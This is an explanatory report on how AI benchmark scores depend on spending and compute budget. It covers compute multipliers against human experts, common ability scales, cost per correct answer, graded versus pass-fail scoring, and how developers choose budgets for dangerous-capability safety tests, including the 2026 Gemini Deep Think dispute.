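| Human side | Cost per 1%, estimated from past work | Experts working under the same limits |
| Horizontal axis | Dollars for tokens and experiments | GPU hours for experiments |
| Experiments | In parallel on 32 GPUs | One at a time on one GPU |
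| Summary | Spending at which people catch up | Ratio of compute at equal scores |

The starting point probably matters most. By March 2026 contributors had already found the easy improvements to NanoGPT, including some that came from other AI agents. A new task still has plenty of easy improvements, and agents are good at finding them quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the agents' chosen solutions, neither those nor the experts' solutions contained a component that was new to the literature.

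TasteVal's tasks also have a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the agents on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the fall was not statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison had known the scoring method.

The choice of axis hides much of the agents' cost advantage. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, mostly in salary. Tokens don't count towards the GPU limit, so the agent could also think between experiments without using any of it. More thinking seemed to help. When Opus 5.0 had to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38% and its cost rose by 53%, though the interval for the efficiency gain includes zero.

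The trend over time depends on whether one measures the gap between two curves horizontally or vertically. The horizontal gap, called the compute multiplier, has doubled about every 3 months for the leading models since December 2025. The vertical gap, which is how much better the final result is, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. Both measurements come from the same runs. Where the expert's curve is nearly flat, the expert needs many more hours to improve the score slightly, so a small vertical gain corresponds to a large horizontal one.

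### When the curves no longer cross

METR's definition of the expenditure horizon assumes that agents run out of improvements sooner than people do, so people eventually catch up. If an agent kept finding a 1% improvement for every $1,000 while people needed $2,500, the agent would be ahead at every budget and the horizon would be undefined.

TasteVal suggests that agents are reaching this stage on some tasks, at least for the length of the test. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (2026) reports another sign of this, from tasks that gave agents up to 12 hours to improve a working program. That test compares agents with finished expert solutions, so it provides one human data point per task rather than the curve needed to calculate a horizon.

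Even if one side leads at the end of a test, the curves could still cross at a larger budget. TasteVal's experts had to stop after at most 120 hours, while METR estimates that NanoGPT's contributors put in about 1,650 hours altogether and were still finding improvements at a steady rate. When the curves haven't crossed by the end of a test, a tester can report only that the horizon lies beyond the largest budget tested on both sides.

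Once people no longer catch up, METR suggests describing agents the way it describes people, by the price of each further 1%. The compute multiplier also remains defined, but when a model beats the expert's best score, a direct comparison measures only how quickly the model reached that score and ignores any later improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 first, then convert the result using Opus 5.0's standing against the experts. They calculated Opus 5.5's figure of 2.3 this way.

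Testing whether people would later overtake the agents requires paying the people to keep working. At METR's rate, another 10% on NanoGPT would cost about $25,000 in human labour, more than twice what METR spent on any one agent.

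## What single numbers can still tell

Full curves are expensive to measure, so many comparisons will keep relying on one number per model. How far a reader can trust that number depends on the shape of the curve it comes from.

### When one score is enough

According to METR's July 2026 review of capability metrics, if a model's score reliably levels off at a fairly low budget, a single score at a fixed higher budget is enough for most purposes.

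HealthBench seems to meet this condition, since all six models in the AISI study levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Readers comparing HealthBench scores from two testers can largely ignore the token limits, as long as both testers used one long run per question. The limits would matter if one tester had split the budget among several runs and kept the best answer, because doing so raised scores a lot even on HealthBench.

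The condition has to hold for every model in the comparison. On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, only the oldest and the newest of the five models levelled off within 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off because it had reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, Mythos Preview, because it had already completed most of the steps. A single score is a fair summary of each of these two models, but it understates what the other three can do, because they were still improving.

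A tester can check the condition from existing runs by seeing whether any model's score still rose over the last tenfold increase in budget.

### Many single scores on one scale

Single scores are also plentiful, which makes them useful for studying progress over several years, because no one benchmark covers such a long period well. Early models all score near zero on a hard benchmark, and recent models all score near 100% on an easy one.

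Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a common scale. They assume that the score of a model on a benchmark follows the curve

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the published scores together. Two models can therefore get comparable abilities without having taken the same test, as long as other models link their benchmarks. The data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of the possible combinations.

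The scale sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense from 2019, at zero. On this scale, GPT-4o has an ability of 1.77 and GPT-5 at high effort has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with an α of 3 and a difficulty of 0, the expected scores are 99.5% for GPT-4o and almost 100% for GPT-5, which are too close to distinguish the two models. On a second invented benchmark with the same α but a difficulty of 2, the expected scores are 33% and 88%.

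Ho and colleagues found that the ability scores of the best models had risen by about 0.55 a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. These scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, while scores on GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%. But a single ability score doesn't show specialization. Claude models did better than their ability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

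Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Many single scores combined can track progress long after the individual benchmarks stop separating the best models.

The index can't show how much of that progress came from larger budgets. For each benchmark, Epoch AI takes a model's highest score across effort settings to capture the upper end of what the model can do. But the highest setting may use far more computation for one model than for another. Suppose a model scores 50% at a small budget and 70% at a large one on the invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2. The first score gives an ability of 2.00, and the second gives 2.28. At 0.55 a year, that difference equals about six months of progress, although the model is the same.

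This affects one of the index's main findings. Epoch AI reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. As Epoch notes, the change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. These models also use much more test-time compute per question, so larger budgets may account for part of the acceleration. The date and size of the change are uncertain too. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data with steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

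*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, shows one way to deal with mixed budgets: it uses a similar statistical model but treats each combination of model and thinking level as a separate test-taker. The gain from more thinking can then be measured on the ability scale. Going from low to medium thinking raised ability by an average of 0.42 on spatial and intuitive tasks, while going from medium to high added only 0.12 to 0.13. On tasks with many constraints, the same two steps added 0.17 and 0.21.

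Epoch could do the same wherever it has scores at several effort levels. Each model would then have a rough performance curve across many benchmarks, though readers would still need the average cost at each level.

### Five numbers from one curve

A tester who has measured a curve may still want one number for a headline or a table. METR's review describes five such numbers that can be calculated from the agent's curve alone. In the table, S(x) is the score after spending x dollars. With budgets of $1, $10, $100 and $1,000, the invented Agent A scores 50%, 55%, 56% and 56%, and the invented Agent B scores 30%, 45%, 60% and 75%.

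| Number | Formula | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | S($10) | 55% | 45% |
| | S($100) | 56% | 60% |
| Score at the plateau | S(x) where the slope falls below 1 point | 56% | None |
| Spending to reach a fixed score | Smallest x with S(x) ≥ 55% | $10 | $46 |
| | Smallest x with S(x) ≥ 70% | Never | $464 |
| Slope | S($1,000) − S($100) | 0 points | 15 points |
| Score net of cost | Highest S(x) − x/v, with v = $1 | 49 | 35 |
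| | Highest S(x) − x/v, with v = $50 | 54.8 | 58 |

Most benchmarks report the score at a fixed level of spending. This score is useful to someone who has exactly that much to spend, but here a different model scores highest at $100 than at $10.

A score at the plateau doesn't require choosing a budget, but Agent B has no plateau. In such cases, testers usually report the score at the largest budget they consider reasonable, which is again a score at a fixed budget.

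The spending needed to reach a fixed score is useful for tracking how quickly an ability gets cheaper, as Gundlach and colleagues did. This measure fails when a model never reaches the target score. It also depends on which target is chosen, since Agent A is much cheaper at 55% but useless at 70%.

The slope shows how much a larger budget would add to the score, but not how high the score is. An agent that improved from 5% to 20% over the same range would have the same slope as Agent B. The slope is a stable property of a model only if the curve is straight when plotted against the logarithm of spending or with both axes logarithmic. METR warns that it may not be straight on either plot.

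The score net of cost depends on how much a percentage point is worth. In the table, *v* is that value in dollars, and each agent's entry is the best result from its four budgets. Agent A wins if a point is worth $1, and Agent B wins if it is worth $50. A company that knows the value of a solved task can use this number to choose a model, but a public leaderboard can't use it to rank models because its readers value the results differently.

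METR also describes numbers that compare an agent with people. One is the amount people spend to reach a given score divided by the amount the agent spends to reach it. If people needed $500 to reach 55%, the ratio would be 50 for Agent A and about 11 for Agent B. Unlike the expenditure horizon, this ratio still works when the agent outscores people at every budget. The ratio is the same at every score only if the agent's curve is the human curve shifted sideways on a logarithmic spending axis.

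### Cost per correct answer

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) judges models by the cost of a correct answer, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success (the measure Irregular used for GPT-5.5). If each attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of attempts until the first success is 1 divided by that chance. A model that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time needs five attempts on average, so a correct answer costs $10. A model that costs $6 per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time needs 1.33 attempts on average, so a correct answer costs $8, even though each attempt costs three times as much.

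The cost of a correct answer can also show when a higher score isn't worth the extra money. Erol and colleagues tested majority voting among three or four answers with six models from 2024 on six benchmarks. Voting didn't reduce the cost of a correct answer on any benchmark. A vote among three answers costs about three times as much as one answer, so it would have to triple the success rate to break even.

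The formula assumes that checking an answer is free, because someone has to know when to stop retrying. If each check costs *k*, the cost per correct answer becomes

(cost per attempt + k) / chance of success

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the same relationship for an agent with a perfect checker. If each check costs $1, the two models cost $15 and $9.33 per correct answer. If each check takes $20 of an expert's time, they cost $110 and $34.67. Checking adds more to the cost of the less reliable model because it produces more wrong answers to check for each correct one. A checker that sometimes rejects correct answers raises the cost further.

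In an extreme example, Erol and colleagues set up a small model to guess at random on GPQA Diamond, whose questions have four options. A correct answer cost about $0.0002, while the best real model lowered the average cost only to $8.07, counting expert labour wherever that was cheaper than the model. The guesser's low cost has no practical value, because anyone who could tell which guesses were right wouldn't need them.

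The other assumption is that retries are independent and have the same chance of success. This is usually false across a benchmark, as it is for parallel runs. If the $2 model's 20% success rate comes from always solving the same fifth of the problems, retrying the failures would add cost without solving any more problems.

Huang (2026) works out the general case in *The Retry Tax*. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, half are hard, with a 10% chance, and each attempt costs $1. One attempt per task solves 50% of them, at $2 per solved task. Nine-tenths of the failures are hard tasks, so a second attempt at every failure raises the share solved only to 59%, and the cost rises to $2.54 per solved task. If every task had a 50% chance instead, the second attempt would raise the share to 75%, and the cost would stay at $2.

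Huang also used four recorded runs by a GPT-5 agent on each of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks to estimate the effect of retries.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks solved | Average cost per solved task | Cost per additional solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $1.32 | $10.14 |

The average cost nearly doubles, but the last tasks cost over 14 times as much as the first ones. Someone deciding whether to allow a fourth attempt should compare the value of a solved task with the $10.14, not the $1.32.

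An average also doesn't show the risk of a high cost. The $2 model needs more than ten attempts about 11% of the time, so about one in nine of its correct answers costs over $20. The $6 model exceeds $20 less than 2% of the time. If a model fails every attempt in a test, the formula gives an infinite cost, even though the failures may be due to chance. Erol and colleagues made eight attempts per problem, and a model with a 5% chance of success fails all eight about two-thirds of the time.

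### Pass or fail as the problem

Most agent benchmarks score each run as a pass or a fail. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*. They concluded that pass-or-fail scoring is often why a benchmark stops separating the best models, even when its tasks are still hard enough.

One pass or fail per task carries little information, and some of that information is wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, the top ten agents are within 3.6 points of each other, and no two differ significantly. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. These errors affected some agents' scores about 2 points more than others', while neighbours on the leaderboard were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, so their order is mostly noise. Plotting the agents' scores against budget wouldn't help, because every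 point on the curves would contain the same kind of error.

Pass/fail grading also gives no credit for doing better than the benchmark requires. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which better solutions earn more points. By contest score, its top ten models fall into three statistically distinct groups. When Dong and colleagues graded the same runs by whether they matched the median human contestant, all ten models fell into one group, although nearly half of all runs beat that contestant. Requiring runs to match the contest winner separated the newer models into two groups, but 89% of the older models then scored zero on every task.

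They propose a graded score instead:

score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

Here *J* is the measured quantity, such as the speed of a program, J_base is a simple baseline, and J_ref is a strong reference solution. If the reference is four times as fast as the baseline, a program twice as fast as the baseline scores 0.5 and one 16 times as fast scores 2. Scores can't go below 0 or above 3, so that no single task dominates the average. A program that doesn't work scores 0.

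To see what pass-or-fail scores leave out, the team re-ran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 with four models and recorded the quantity each test checks. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on passes. On one task, all their runs passed, but the median speed-up was 10.9-fold for Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two. On another task, the median error ranged from 0.016 to 0.60, a 37-fold difference.

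The overall ranking improved much less. Graded scores separated four of the six pairs of models, while pass rates separated three. Graded scores also help only in limited cases. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and the team found no such tasks in samples from SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests where pass rates still separated the best models, graded scores separated them slightly less well.

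### Scores without natural units

Even a graded score may not have units that mean anything outside the benchmark. How many points an improvement adds depends on which tasks the designers chose. If 60 of 300 mathematics problems depend on the same technique, a model that learns it gains 20 percentage points. If only six did, the same improvement would add 2. This is sometimes called the Y-axis problem. It makes scores reasonable for rough rankings and milestones, but unreliable for judging whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

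Performance curves have the same problem. Suppose a model can solve all 100 tasks in a set, and 60 of them take 1 million tokens, 10 take 10 million and 30 take 100 million. The curve rises from 60% to 70% and then to 100%. A tester who stops at 10 million tokens sees a gain of only 10 points from the last tenfold increase and misses the gain of 30 points from the next one. With a different mix of tasks, the same model could have produced a straight line.

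Some summary numbers depend less than others on the scale used for performance. Stretching part of the vertical axis changes a curve's slope, but not the budget at which two curves cross or the budget at which a model reaches a given level of performance. Both budgets still depend on which tasks are in the set.

Units such as dollars, hours of human work or the speed of a program have a meaning outside the benchmark, though they still may not match what a user values. For a task where reliability matters, METR suggests the scale

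−log₁₀(1 − p)

where *p* is the chance of success. It gives 1 for 90%, 2 for 99% and 3 for 99.9%, so each step means a tenth as many failures. On this scale, going from 40% to 45% adds only 0.04, while going from 95% to 99% adds 0.7. A curve that looks nearly flat in percentage points can therefore still be rising steeply for a user who can't afford failures.

Combining many benchmarks, as Epoch does, may cancel some of the distortions. But developers and testers tend to create similar benchmarks, aimed at tasks that current models can almost do, so twenty benchmarks that show the same trend may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

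### Graded scores still need a budget

Better scoring doesn't remove the need to compare models at different budgets. EdgeBench already gives graded scores, and the gaps between the models it tested still changed between 2 and 12 hours. In the Terminal-Bench rerun, Opus 5 found much faster programs than two models with the same number of passes. The rerun didn't vary the budget, so it can't show whether the other two would have caught up with more tokens.

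Dong and colleagues recommend reporting cost on a separate axis. The ten leading agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were tied on passes, but among the six that logged their tokens, median use per run differed by a factor of 7.3. When the team combined quality and cost into one score on ALE-Bench, the score mostly ranked the models by cost. Changing the weight on cost from half to double made 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs swap places.

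Graded scoring can also change the shape of the curve. Suppose an agent trying to speed up a database query passes the test after 1 million tokens but keeps making the query faster until 10 million. Between those two points, a pass-or-fail curve will be flat and a graded curve will rise. A tester using the pass-or-fail curve would conclude that METR's condition holds and that one score is enough. Graded scores are therefore a safer way to check for a plateau when a task has a measurable quantity. When a task has only one right end state, the tester can still vary the budget.

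## Choosing budgets for safety tests

Before releasing a model, the largest developers use test scores to decide whether it has passed a danger threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a cyberattack or with making a biological weapon. A model that has passed a threshold needs stronger safeguards. The tests must give a yes-or-no answer, but if ability grows with spending, that answer can depend on how much the tester spent.

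### How far away a threshold is

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at 60% on a set of cyber tasks, and its new model scores 45% with $100 per attempt. If each tenfold increase in budget adds *b* points, the model reaches the threshold at a budget of

test budget × 10^((threshold − score) / b)

With a *b* of 10, the model reaches the threshold at about $3,200 per attempt. A user who can pay this has a model above the threshold, although the developer correctly reported a score below it. With a *b* of 20 the model reaches the threshold at about $560, and with a *b* of 5 at $100,000. The score at $100 is 45% in all three cases, so that score alone isn't enough to work out the budget needed to reach the threshold.

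Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an "alert threshold" below each critical capability level, the level at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The gap between the two has to cover progress until the company's next round of tests. In the example, an alert threshold at 45% would leave a gap of 15 points, and a user with 32 times the tester's budget would raise the score by those 15 points before any new model appeared. Google DeepMind acknowledges that other actors may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do, and concludes that its tests have to be conservative.

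A developer therefore has to decide whose budget a threshold refers to. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories to the EU's code of practice for AI developers must use test methods that match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use, for example by adapting test-time compute. A developer could then set one threshold at 60% for $1,000, with lone amateurs in mind, and another at 60% for $1 million, with well-funded groups in mind. It would have to revisit these thresholds regularly because, as AISI points out, budgets that are prohibitive today may become accessible as tokens get cheaper.

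### The Gemini 3 Deep Think dispute

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models spend much more computation on a question, partly by exploring several hypotheses in parallel. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that the Gemini 2.5 version, released in August 2025, had its own model card with a full safety review. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes additional training, so this version was more than a setting. For the next generation, Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* presented Deep Think as an enhanced reasoning mode that safety testers would get before subscribers.

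In February 2026 Google released an upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think without a safety report. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, up from 45.1% for the previous version. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected the reactions in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. One critic, Nathan Calvin, objected that companies would face scrutiny for disclosing risks but not for publishing nothing. After correcting its first statement, Google said that its framework didn't technically require a new assessment, but that it had run additional safety tests and would share them shortly.

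Noam Brown thought the critics had focused on the wrong problem. He argued that anyone willing to build a scaffold that used even more compute could already get abilities far beyond Deep Think's. He blamed the safety reports for the underlying models, which didn't estimate what those models could do with, say, $1,000 of compute and a really good scaffold. Most companies, he noted, had written their safety frameworks around 2023, before test-time compute made much difference. If safety reports normally included such estimates, he argued, releasing Deep Think would probably have changed little, except to give casual users easier access to a good scaffold.

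The upgrade ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released shortly afterwards. People assumed at the time that it was Gemini 3 Pro with more compute. The ARC-AGI-2 scores show why the difference matters.

| Underlying model | Without Deep Think | With Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 84.6% |

The new model accounts for at least 39.5 of the 53.5 points between the lowest score and the highest. According to Mowshowitz's post *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, Deep Think cost 100 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro and scored 45.1% instead of 31.1%, a gain of 7 points per tenfold increase in cost. At that rate, Gemini 3 Pro would have needed over 40 million times its normal budget to reach 84.6%. Nobody would have predicted the February upgrade from a performance curve for Gemini 3 Pro. Brown's claim may still have been true of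 other companies' models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 69.2% at $3.47 per task, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Gemini Takes the Lead*.

When Mowshowitz replied to Brown, he still believed that only the scaffold was new. He argued that if Google's scaffold was no better than what outsiders could already build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a similar one when it first released that model. If the scaffold was appreciably better, it needed its own tests. He added that a large part of the cost of using a big budget is working out how to spend it well. If a user would have to spend $100,000 building a scaffold before running ten queries at $1,000 each, a product with the scaffold built in cuts the total from $110,000 to $10,000. Brown treated easier access as a minor exception, but someone with $20,000 could use the ability only through the product. Mowshowitz has the better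 argument here, at least for thresholds that depend on what a misuser can afford.

Google's test results later showed little added danger. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation focused on Deep Think mode. On cyber tests, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it once the testers counted the cost of computation. Even with high spending, Deep Think showed no greater cyber ability. The same mode had raised the puzzle score, so a jump on a general benchmark was a poor guide to this risk. But Google had to run the safety tests to learn that, and outsiders couldn't see the results when the upgrade came out. The card doesn't give the scores or budgets behind the cyber finding.

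Under the April version of its framework, Google DeepMind fully reassesses a later version of a model only if that version is materially more capable and the added capability could undermine the case that it is safe. It checks for such improvements at the end of a post-training run, which follows the main phase of training. A mode that just spends more compute involves no new training, so it is unclear whether the rule covers it. OpenAI addresses such modes more directly. It generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with parallel test-time compute, and tests Pro separately where it judges that this setting could materially change the risk.

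### Forecasting from cheap runs

A developer that can't test at every budget a user might choose could test at smaller budgets and project the curve from those scores, as Brown suggests. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points on its cyber tasks. The simplest forecast is therefore a straight line through two low-budget scores, with the budget on a logarithmic axis. AISI still lists it as an open question whether forecasts from low-budget runs can work.

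EdgeBench allows a rough check because it reports five models' scores after 2, 4 and 12 hours of work. The table compares each model's actual score at 12 hours with the score predicted by extending a straight line through its scores at 2 and 4 hours.

| Model | Forecast for 12 hours | Actual score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.3 | 51.3 | +5.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5 | 48.4 | +2.1 |
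| GPT-5.4 | 40.8 | 39.3 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33.1 | 31.0 | +2.1 |

The line was right for one model and too high for the other four, with the largest error for the strongest model. In a safety test, an overestimate is at least the more cautious error. On FrontierML, where agents buy computing power for experiments, extrapolating from Claude Opus 5.5's scores at $10 and $50 gives 58.4 at $200, and the actual score was 58.8. But these forecasts extend only three or four times beyond the budgets of the cheap runs, and a safety test may need forecasts a hundred or a thousand times beyond them.

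Chance errors grow quickly over such distances. Suppose a tester measures scores at 1 million and 10 million tokens in separate runs, each with a standard error of 2 points. The forecast for 1 billion tokens is

3 × (score at 10 million) − 2 × (score at 1 million)

and its standard error is 2 × √(3² + 2²), or about 7 points. The 95% interval then extends 14 points either way, which is wide enough to leave many threshold decisions open. AISI warns that its own samples are too small for precise success rates, and that its curves and plateaus could shift with more runs.

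The curve may also bend at budgets above those of the cheap runs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* uses made-up data to illustrate what its author expects. At first, a model can do tasks twice as long for about twice the cost, as people can. Past some task length, its performance levels off, and each further improvement takes more compute than the last. Cheap runs would fall in the first stretch, so they wouldn't show where it ends.

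Results from older models are only partly useful for choosing a new model's token budget. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, while the rate of gain per token shows no consistent trend. An older model's rate of gain may therefore be a reasonable first guess for a new model's, but the older model will probably plateau at a smaller budget than the new one.

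On some tasks, runs with small budgets include no successes from which to forecast. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A forecast based on completions below that budget would predict zero at every budget. Counting completed steps shows progress at smaller budgets, but the last steps may be harder than the first.

### Gains beyond the training range

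The way developers train models may explain why some curves level off and others keep rising. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) notes that reasoning models learn to use extra compute through training in which each task takes only a limited amount. A model trained with up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task may stop improving after 100,000 tokens, or it may keep improving at a million or even a billion. Tillman calls this continued improvement compute extrapolation. He thinks early reasoning models such as o1 stopped improving at their training limit, and that developers began to master compute extrapolation only in the past year, perhaps only in some domains.

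If a model stops improving at the training limit, its developer can test it at that limit and treat the result as a ceiling for that method of using compute. If the model keeps improving beyond the limit, there is no obvious budget at which to stop testing. Tillman therefore thinks compute extrapolation makes it much harder to test for dangerous abilities.

He defines the training limit, N, so that 99% of all training compute goes to tasks that use at most N each. The most compute used on any single task would be too sensitive to outliers as a limit. Suppose every training task uses 10¹⁷ operations except one, which uses 10²¹. The model can't have learned much from that one task, so using 10²¹ operations on a test task should still count as extrapolation.

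Tillman proposes two measures of how well extrapolation works. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. He believes it may often be between 1,000 and 1,000,000, or not exist at all. The slope, *p*, compares the gain beyond N with the gain that a curve *f*, fitted to results below N, would predict for a larger amount of compute C:

observed score = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

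If a model scores 40 points at N, and the curve predicts 50 at ten times N but the model scores 46, then

p = (46 − 40) / (50 − 40) = 0.6

The extra compute produced 60% of the predicted gain. A *p* of 1 would mean that the curve continued unchanged, and a *p* of 0 that the gains ended at N. A tester who extends a line from runs below N implicitly assumes a *p* of 1. If the danger threshold were 48 points, that tester would predict that this model exceeds it at ten times N, but the model scored below 48 in the actual run.

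*p* depends on the choice of *f*. If the tester had fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted 47 points instead of 50, the same result of 46 would give a *p* of 0.86. As Tillman notes, *p* probably also decreases further from N. If the original curve predicts 60 points at 100 times N and the model scores 49, *p* falls to 0.45. A developer therefore can't apply a *p* measured just beyond the limit to much larger budgets. Using the previous model's *p* is also risky, because Tillman expects both the slope and the ceiling to rise as models get better at managing long contexts and working in groups.

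Outsiders can't calculate *p* because developers don't publish how much compute they use per training task. A tester such as AISI therefore can't tell whether its low-budget runs end below N or far above it. Developers could fix this by giving testers N in confidence.

### Runs too expensive or too slow to finish

Developers need some expensive runs to check even a good forecast. At $10,000 per run, 2,000 runs would cost $20 million, so they will often be able to afford only a few at the highest budgets.

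A handful of runs can show that a model has an ability, but it is weak evidence that the model lacks one. A single genuine success is enough for the first. If the model fails all *n* runs, the highest success rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails every run of a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 45% after five runs, 26% after ten and 6% after fifty. After five failures at $10,000 each, the model might still succeed almost half the time. The expensive runs are therefore best spent on the few tasks that would settle whether the model is over the threshold, with cheaper runs covering the rest.

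A year-long run can't finish before a release that is two months away, however much the developer spends. But if the work can't be divided among parallel agents, nobody outside the company can complete such a run until a year after release. A developer that keeps its own runs going after release, with scaffolds and budgets as good as users have, should therefore see a dangerous result about as early as any user. It could then restrict access to a model on its own servers, but couldn't recall one whose weights people have already downloaded, so tests before release matter more for open models. Google DeepMind's framework provides for assessments before and after deployment, but doesn't commit the company to long runs of this kind.

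### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is working on a way to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach, the set of tasks it can solve at all, has stopped growing with more compute. Suppose a model can solve 20 of 50 tasks with 1 million tokens, 31 with 5 million, 36 with 25 million and still 36 with 125 million. The minimum informative budget is then about 25 million tokens. A failure at that budget suggests the model can't do the task, whereas a failure at 1 million may only mean it ran out of tokens.

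Finding this budget takes more tokens than using it, because the tester has to run the model at 125 million tokens to learn that 25 million was enough. The result may not hold for the next model if useful budgets keep growing. For the three models that were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, the minimum informative budget may be larger than any AISI tried.

Reach can also level off because none of the 50 tasks needs between 25 and 125 million tokens, or because the scaffold lets the model stop early. A tester should therefore check that the suite contains longer tasks and that the runs used the extra tokens.

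The minimum informative budget doesn't depend on what a misuser could pay, but a developer needs to test only up to the smaller of the two amounts. If the minimum informative budget is 25 million tokens and they cost $50, almost anyone can afford the model's full ability, and testing beyond that budget adds nothing. If the minimum informative budget were $1 million per attempt and the threshold concerned people with $10,000 to spend, the developer could stop at $10,000.

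### What developers report in 2026

OpenAI has published something close to what Brown asked for. The system card for the preview of GPT-5.6 shows "a curve across different levels of effort" instead of a single score. The curve covers only the effort levels tested, but a user with an elaborate scaffold could spend far more. OpenAI also still states its conclusions as categories. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies all three models in the family as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none as High in AI self-improvement. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still organizes most of its capability tests by whether they inform a High or a Critical rating. A curve would be more useful for such ratings if OpenAI also stated the cost at which each threshold applies.

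Google DeepMind's framework commits testers to seek "appropriate" scaffolding and inference compute for the threats in question, but sets no amount. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability, and the choice of budget is a clear example. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate sections on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best, including one for cybersecurity.

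When Google DeepMind assesses AI research ability, it also counts its own progress in speeding up research as evidence, because it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into such research than it does. This partly avoids the budget problem, since the company's everyday use of its models is a test at a very high budget. The approach wouldn't work for cyberattacks or biological weapons, where the people of concern are outside the company.

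Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 charts scores at each effort level on Humanity's Last Exam, which is a general benchmark rather than a safety test. The Future of Life Institute recorded in November 2025 that Anthropic had used flexible token limits in cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Five attempts is a small budget compared with the fifty that a persistent user could easily make.
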